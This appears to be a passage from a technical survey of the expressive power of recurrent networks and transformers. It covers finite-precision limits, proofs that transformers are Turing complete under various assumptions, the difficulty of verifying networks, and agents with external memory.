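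The experiments support a difference in what the two architectures learn, but the theoretical claim needs a qualification, because an unbounded counter needs numbers of unbounded size. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24 again, so a counter that goes up by ones stops at 16,777,216. An LSTM with a fixed number of bits is therefore a finite automaton too. Nowak and colleagues list the 2018 paper among those that leave the details of finite-precision arithmetic underspecified. Counting still takes far fewer bits than storing a stack. Counting to n takes about log₂ n bits, whereas a stack of n bits takes 2n. A 32-bit floating-point number can hold a count in the millions or a stack of 12 symbols.

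Later research has turned to which finite automata an architecture can implement, and to newer architectures. Many of these are linear RNNs, which update their memory by multiplication and addition, without a squashing function. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) summarises results by Grazzi and colleagues on such networks at finite precision. If the matrices that update the memory have only positive eigenvalues, the network cannot solve parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, although a two-state automaton can. A negative multiplier helps because it can flip the sign of a stored value each time a 1 arrives. Counting modulo 3 requires matrices that are not triangular, and certain products of simple matrices are enough for every regular language, that is, every language a finite automaton can recognise.

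The number format also matters. Nowak and colleagues study networks in which each unit multiplies its previous value by a non-negative number and adds an input term. These networks cannot count modulo an even number in floating-point arithmetic, but with unsigned integers they can count modulo any even number.

### How much precision a finite run needs

One reply to the precision objection is that every actual run is finite, and Siegelmann calculates in her dissertation how many bits such a run requires. Consider a network with N neurons and M input lines. Let L = N + M + 1, and let W exceed the largest absolute weight by at least 1. Suppose every weight, and every neuron's value after each step, is truncated to a fixed number of bits. Each weighted sum magnifies existing errors by a factor of at most LW, and σ never increases them. After t steps, the total error is therefore at most (LW)^t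 times a quantity that depends only on the size of the truncation errors.

The final answer can tolerate an error of almost 1/4, so Siegelmann changes the output neurons from σ(f) to σ(2f − 1/2), which turns any f below 1/4 into 0 and any f above 3/4 into 1. The truncation errors then only need to be smaller than about (LW)^−T, where T is the length of the run. This takes about T·log₂(LW) bits, so precision linear in T suffices. For a network with 886 neurons, two input lines and no weight above 8, the bound is about 13 bits per step. This bound covers the worst case for arbitrary networks, but a stack grows by only two binary places with each push.

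Some finite precision is therefore enough for any given running time. But the halting problem concerns runs whose length nobody knows in advance, and no single precision is enough for all of them. Siegelmann likewise claims that, for any time T, some size of error does no harm up to T, and therefore calls the networks only "mildly" robust.

### Letting the memory grow

Another reply is to keep the precision fixed and add neurons. Siegelmann showed in her dissertation that a growing network could spread the tape over many neurons. Chung and Siegelmann turn this into a fixed network with two growing memory modules, one for each half of the tape. Each module is a stack of neurons, each of which holds p tape symbols.

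The network itself keeps only the symbols nearest the head. "Guard" neurons track how many of these symbols are on each side of the head. If a move would leave none on one side, the network pops a neuron holding p more symbols from that side's module. If a move would leave p + 1, it packs the p symbols farthest from the head into a new neuron and pushes that onto the module. Neurons deep in the module stay unchanged for many steps, so the amount of computation per update does not depend on the length of the tape.

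To simulate a Turing machine with s states and g tape symbols, the network needs 2g + ⌈log₂ s⌉ + sg + 19 neurons outside the modules. For a known universal machine with 6 states and 4 symbols, that comes to 54. The network takes three updates to simulate each step of this machine, but a universal machine this small is slow, and may need on the order of T^6 steps to simulate T steps of another machine.

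The 54 neurons do not include the contents of the modules, which grow with the tape. Chung and Siegelmann also describe a version with no modules, in which every neuron belongs to the network from the start. For a tape of F cells, this version needs about 10F/p neurons plus a fixed number, where p is the number of symbols stored per neuron. With p = 8, simulating the small universal machine on a tape of 8,000 cells takes 10,046 neurons. They conclude that the unlimited tape can be stored in the precision of some neurons, the number of neurons or a separate memory. Their construction still needs an unlimited resource, but puts it in a more practical place.

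Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, reach a similar conclusion about recurrent models that call external tools. A fixed-precision model and its tool together form a larger finite automaton if the tool has finitely many states and processes its inputs and commands in a finite-state way. Giving the model an unlimited tape with commands to read, write and move is enough to make it Turing complete, even though each command affects at most one cell. If a network can write to external storage, a verifier therefore cannot determine the number of possible states from the network alone.

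### Ordinary computers are finite too

A laptop has a fixed number of bits, so by the same reasoning it is a finite automaton. Computer scientists still find it useful to model laptops as Turing machines, partly because an algorithm does not usually depend on the size of the memory. The same program can run on a machine with more memory and handle larger inputs. The comparison supports the theorem to the extent that the same weights, given more memory, would continue the same computation.

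The constructed networks pass this test. Their weights can stay fixed while exact-arithmetic software gives the neurons more digits or a memory module adds neurons. Trained networks may well fail it. The LSTMs that Weiss and colleagues trained went wrong at n = 256, far below the limit of 32-bit counting, because their learned gates were slightly inaccurate. Computing with more digits would not have removed the resulting drift.

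A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has more than 100 billion bits, so many programs never come near its limit, whereas a 32-bit stack neuron reaches its limit at the thirteenth symbol. The defence therefore supports the claim that a fixed set of weights can express any algorithm if its memory can grow, but not the claim that a particular trained network of fixed precision behaves like a Turing machine.

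### Decidable but not feasible

If a network has fixed precision and no external memory, reachability is decidable. A network of 886 neurons with 32 bits each has 28,352 bits of state, and so at most 2^28,352 states, a number with 8,535 digits. As with threshold networks, a verifier can run the network from a given starting point until a state must have repeated, which takes at most that many steps. For a box of starting points, the verifier does this for every point in the box that the hardware can represent.

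This procedure needs only a polynomial amount of memory, since it stores just the current starting point, the current state and a counter of about 28,352 bits. Reachability is therefore in PSPACE. But the running time can be astronomical, and the construction by Chung and Siegelmann implies that there is probably no fast general method. Deciding whether a Turing machine halts without leaving a tape of F cells is a standard PSPACE-complete problem, which means it is among the hardest in PSPACE. Their version without modules turns this problem into a reachability question about a fixed-precision network whose size is proportional to F. A fast algorithm for reachability would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, including every problem in NP. No such algorithm is known, though nobody has proved that one is impossible.

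An algorithm can search a finite automaton quickly relative to the length of a list of all its states. Verifying a network is harder because the algorithm receives only the weights, and the automaton they describe may be exponentially larger. Verifiers can sometimes avoid the full search by ruling out many states at once, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and no known method is fast for every network.

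Limiting the number of steps makes the worst case less difficult, but the problem is still hard. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that verifying a single pass is NP-hard even for networks with just one layer. The problem also remains hard if the verifier is allowed a margin of error. Bournez and colleagues consider a verifier that must answer yes if some starting point comes within δ of the target and no if none comes within 2δ, and may answer either way in between. When the number of steps is limited and the limit is written in unary, this problem is NP-complete for networks of width 6 with tanh, the sigmoid and most other common activations.

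A verifier also has to use the same arithmetic as the network it checks. For example, a network might push thirteen 1s onto an empty stack and then pop until the stack is empty. A proof in exact fractions would correctly show that the network stops after thirteen pops, but in 32-bit arithmetic it never stops.

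## Are transformers Turing complete, and in what sense?

The recurrent networks discussed so far carry their memory from step to step in the values of their neurons. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current large language models, has no such state. It processes a whole sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once through a fixed number of layers, so one pass can only carry out a fixed number of sequential steps. Longer computations require the model to generate tokens one at a time, appending each to the sequence and reading the longer sequence to produce the next. The tokens it writes before its answer are called a chain of thought.

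Within a layer, positions exchange information through attention. Each position computes three vectors, called its query, key and value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key is a score, and a weighting function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The position receives the weighted average of the values. Softmax makes each weight proportional to e^score, so every position gets some weight. Hard attention, a simplification common in proofs, divides all the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. Only softmax is widely used, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Attention by itself ignores order, so transformers add positional encodings, which are numbers that depend on a token's place in the sequence.

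### A tape stored as a log

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that transformers with positional encodings are Turing complete. Like Siegelmann and Sontag, they assume exact rational numbers, but they also assume hard attention. Their transformer has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that generates vectors one at a time, at each step reading all the vectors it has already generated.

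The vector for time i records the Turing machine's state and the symbol under its head. Given the vectors up to time t, three decoder layers produce the next one:

1. The first layer applies the machine's rules to every recorded state and symbol. This gives the next state, the symbol written and the direction of the move.
2. The second layer locates the head. If a move to the right counts as +1 and a move to the left as −1, the number of the head's cell is the sum of all the moves so far. Attention with equal weights gives their average, which is the cell number divided by the number of steps.
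3. The third layer finds the symbol in that cell. It attends to the machine's latest visit there and copies the symbol written at that time.

Suppose the head starts in cell 0 and moves right, right and left. The average move is 1/3, so after three steps the head is in cell 1. It was last there at time 1, and the third layer copies whatever the machine wrote then. If the head reaches a cell for the first time, the network supplies a blank. The decoder handles the input separately, copying it from the encoder in its first steps.

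The vectors have 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 entries for a machine with |Q| states and |Σ| symbols, or 39 entries for 6 states and 4 symbols.

The recurrent network keeps the tape in the digits of two neurons and overwrites it at every step. The transformer instead outputs a log of the whole run, which it never overwrites, and works out the contents of a tape cell from the log when it needs them. The log grows with the running time, even if the Turing machine uses very little tape.

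The numbers in the transformer also need more digits as the run gets longer, because they have to distinguish more positions. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, estimate that the precision in the 2021 journal version of the proof grows with the logarithm of the running time, whereas the precision of a stack neuron grows with the amount of tape. In 2020, Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues gave another proof, in which a transformer simulates a recurrent network, so the tape is again stored in the digits of numbers.

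Pérez and colleagues also proved that their result depends on positional encodings and on growing precision. Without positional encodings, the network's output depends only on the proportions of the symbols in the input. The strings ab and aabb are both half a's, so the network produces the same output for both and therefore cannot recognise the strings with an even number of a's, which a two-state automaton can. It can, however, recognise the strings with more a's than b's, which no finite automaton can.

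With fixed precision, a positional encoding has finitely many values, so it only enlarges the alphabet. The argument about proportions then applies to the larger alphabet, so the model is not Turing complete.

### What later proofs changed

The decoder in the 2019 proof feeds vectors back into itself, whereas a language model feeds back tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In 2024, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal adapted the proof to a decoder with no encoder, whose chain of thought records one machine step per token. They kept hard attention and logarithmically growing precision, and made some changes to the standard architecture. If the chain of thought can be polynomially long in the input length, these transformers solve exactly the problems in P. Without one, they can solve only problems that shallow logic circuits can solve.

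*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) also fixes the precision. Its transformer simulates a Post machine, a finite automaton with a queue, which can do whatever a Turing machine can by cycling the tape's contents through the queue. The context window serves as the queue, and each token holds a symbol and a state. To produce the next token, the network needs only the symbol in the oldest token and the state in the newest. One layer with one attention head is enough. The positional encoding is 2 for the oldest token, 1 for the newest and 0 for the rest, so hard attention picks out the oldest. The new token then enters the window and the oldest drops out.

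Because old steps disappear, the window only has to be as long as the tape the machine uses. Li and Wang prove that, for any bound s at least the length of the input, constant-size transformers with windows proportional to s solve exactly the problems that Turing machines solve with tape proportional to s. The simulation is slow, since a run of t steps on s cells takes up to about t·s tokens. The transformer is also constant in size only if we leave out the positional encoding. This encoding has to change with the length of the window so that the value 2 still falls on the oldest token, while all the other parameters stay the same.

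These proofs use hard attention to look up a single token exactly, whereas softmax attention always gives the other tokens some weight. *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids exact look-ups by simulating a counter machine, a finite automaton with a few counters that hold whole numbers. Each token in the chain of thought records the transition the machine just made. A counter's value is its starting value plus all the changes to it, so the network only has to count how often each token has appeared. To test whether a string has an even number of a's, for example, the machine starts a counter at the number of a's and keeps subtracting 2 to see whether the counter reaches 0.

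Counting ignores order, so this method alone cannot recognise palindromes. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a special positional encoding, and the network writes filler tokens until the sequence's length, in binary, encodes where a given letter occurs in the input. The simulation can take exponentially many tokens. The proof also multiplies the attention scores by log n, where n is the sequence's length, a factor absent from the standard definition of attention.

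Transformers were trained with and without the extra encoding on five arithmetic tasks, such as recognising prime numbers in binary, using inputs of up to 100 symbols. On inputs of 201 to 300 symbols, accuracy was 100% on every task with the encoding and 0% without it.

Brösamle and Eckstein combine softmax with low precision and let the network grow instead. All activations in their basic construction are −1, 0 or 1. Several neurons store a position in binary, and successive layers find the latest visit to a cell by binary search, so depth and width grow with the logarithm of the running time. Extra neurons correct the small errors from softmax and rounding by moving any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 to that number, much as σ restores bits in a recurrent network. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens.

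In a second version, the model regularly writes a summary of the machine's tape, state and head positions and continues from the summary alone. The context then grows with the space the machine uses, and the network's size grows with the logarithm of that space.

They also trained small transformers to imitate a search algorithm on Sudokus. A six-layer model did well with summaries but badly on chains of thought approaching 16,000 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit activations made almost no difference. This supports their choice to scale the network rather than the precision, though only for one task. A larger model with summaries solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which take between 1 and 9 million tokens, after training on puzzles that take at most 4,096.

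In the table, t is the running time of the simulated machine and s is the space it uses.

| Proof | Attention | Stays fixed | Grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Hard | Layers, width, weights | Precision with log t, output sequence with t |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard | Layers, width, weights | Precision with log t, context with t |
| Li and Wang | Hard | Layers, width, weights, precision | Window with s (the positional encoding changes to match) |
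| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Layers, width, weights | Context exponentially with t, precision with t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, no summaries | Softmax | Precision, very nearly | Layers and width with log t, context with t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | Softmax | Precision, very nearly | Layers and width with log s, context with s |

### One network or a family of networks

Something grows in every one of these proofs. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that such results describe a family of transformers, with larger members for longer inputs, and do not show that a single deployed model is Turing complete. A deployed model has a fixed window and fixed precision, so its power depends on what the surrounding software does with text that no longer fits:

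- If the software replaces old text with a summary inside the window, the system has only a constant amount of memory.
- If it keeps the text outside the window, feeds the model from the front and appends each new token at the end, the system has memory proportional to the length of the input.
- If it can run Python programs, the system is Turing complete whatever the transformer does.

Whether a transformer counts as one network or a family of networks depends partly on how one treats arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, the transformer of Pérez and colleagues is a single network with the same weights for inputs of every length. It becomes a family only when one has to choose a number format.

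*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on single softmax transformers with fixed precision and the rotary positional encoding that many current models use. Even with an unlimited context window and chain of thought, no such transformer can match a Turing machine on all inputs if the machine gives a different answer each time part of the input is repeated once more. Arithmetic is an example, since 1+1, 1+1+1, 1+1+1+1 and so on all have different values.

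The rotary encoding consists of sines and cosines, and with rounding it repeats after a certain number of positions. Once the input contains enough identical tokens, adding another batch of the right size doesn't change the network's computation at the end of the input. Either softmax gives the extra tokens weights that round to zero, or there are already so many identical tokens that the sum in the softmax denominator overflows and all the weights become zero. The network therefore produces the same next token with and without the extra batch. The same argument applies to every later token, so both inputs lead to the same chain of thought and the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them.

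This proof depends on a particular treatment of overflow. It also uses more than 10^(2q) repetitions when numbers have q decimal places, which is over 100 million for q = 4. It rules out being correct on inputs of all lengths, but provides little information about inputs of ordinary length.

Qiao and colleagues find a different obstacle for transformers with exact arithmetic. In a softmax transformer with L layers, changing one token before the last in an input of length n changes the next-token scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. This bound tends to zero as n grows, so a fixed network cannot do arithmetic on inputs of every length while keeping a fixed margin between the scores of its chosen token and the runner-up. Whether it could do so without such a margin remains open.

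These limits don't apply to the positive results, which rely on different definitions of a transformer. Hard attention can put all its weight on one token among a million. Jiang and colleagues get a similar effect with softmax by multiplying the scores by log n. A token whose score is g higher than another's then gets n^g times the weight, so a token that leads every other by more than 1 outweighs all of them together. Li and Wang use hard attention and adjust the positional encoding to the window, while Qiao and colleagues require one encoding for all lengths. Brösamle and Eckstein use larger networks for longer computations.

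### Agents with external memory

A fixed-precision transformer can also be part of a larger system that is Turing complete, as with the recurrent models that Zubić and colleagues connected to an external tape. Qiao and colleagues prove this for agents, which call a model in a loop and store the results outside it. In their construction, the memory holds the tape, with the machine's state written next to the head's position. One transformer determines whether to stop. If the run continues, a simple tool extracts the state and the symbols on either side of it, a second transformer generates the replacement, and another tool inserts it into the memory. The second transformer reads only a short segment, so the precision it needs does not depend on the length of the input. One transformer can do both tasks if a special token marks which one to do.

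The tools are the same for every Turing machine, and the transformers contain the machine's rules. This makes the result more informative than it would be if the agent could run Python, though the unlimited memory is still outside the model.

They also compared single models with agents on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators, using Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM4.5-air. The single model had to answer in one response of at most 1,024 tokens. In the agent, the model chose an operator, a tool fetched the two numbers beside it, the model calculated the result, and a tool wrote it back. With 30 operators, the agents were ahead by 23 percentage points with Llama, 18 with Qwen and 35 with GLM. On short expressions they sometimes did no better than the single models, because every extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

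Over the whole test, GLM4.5-air scored 72.9% alone and 83.4% as an agent:

| Errors by GLM4.5-air | Single model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 341 | 126 |
| Truncated or badly formatted output | 11 | 90 |
| Total | 352 | 216 |

The agent could use far more tokens, because it made many calls of up to 512 tokens each. But truncation accounts for at most 11 of the single model's 352 errors. The experiment shows that breaking up a calculation makes these models more reliable. It does not test the impossibility theorem, because expressions with 30 operators are far too short for the rounding effects in the proof to appear.

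### Unlimited generation and bounded windows

If generation can continue forever and some form of memory can grow, halting is undecidable for transformers, by the same reduction as for recurrent networks. No algorithm can determine, for every transformer of the kind that Pérez and colleagues construct and every input, whether the transformer ever outputs a vector that records the halting state. Halting is also undecidable for agents with unlimited external memory, even if the transformers inside them have fixed precision.

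A bounded window makes the question decidable if the system keeps nothing outside it. If such a system always picks the most likely token, the contents of the window determine everything that follows, so a verifier can run the system until the contents repeat, as with fixed-precision recurrent networks. If the system picks tokens at random, the verifier has to follow every token with a nonzero probability, but the number of possible windows is still finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 256,000 tokens, a size that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example, there are 10^1,280,000 ways to fill the window.

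Li and Wang's construction turns a Turing machine with a bounded tape into a transformer whose window is proportional to the length of that tape. Determining whether such a transformer ever outputs a given token is therefore PSPACE-complete, so there is probably no fast general method for doing it.

The system that keeps its text outside the window and appends new tokens at the end is an intermediate case. Its text never gets longer than the prompt, so a verifier can determine whether any given prompt leads to a forbidden output. But no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether there is a prompt of any length that leads to one, because the same question is undecidable for Turing machines that use only as much tape as their input occupies.
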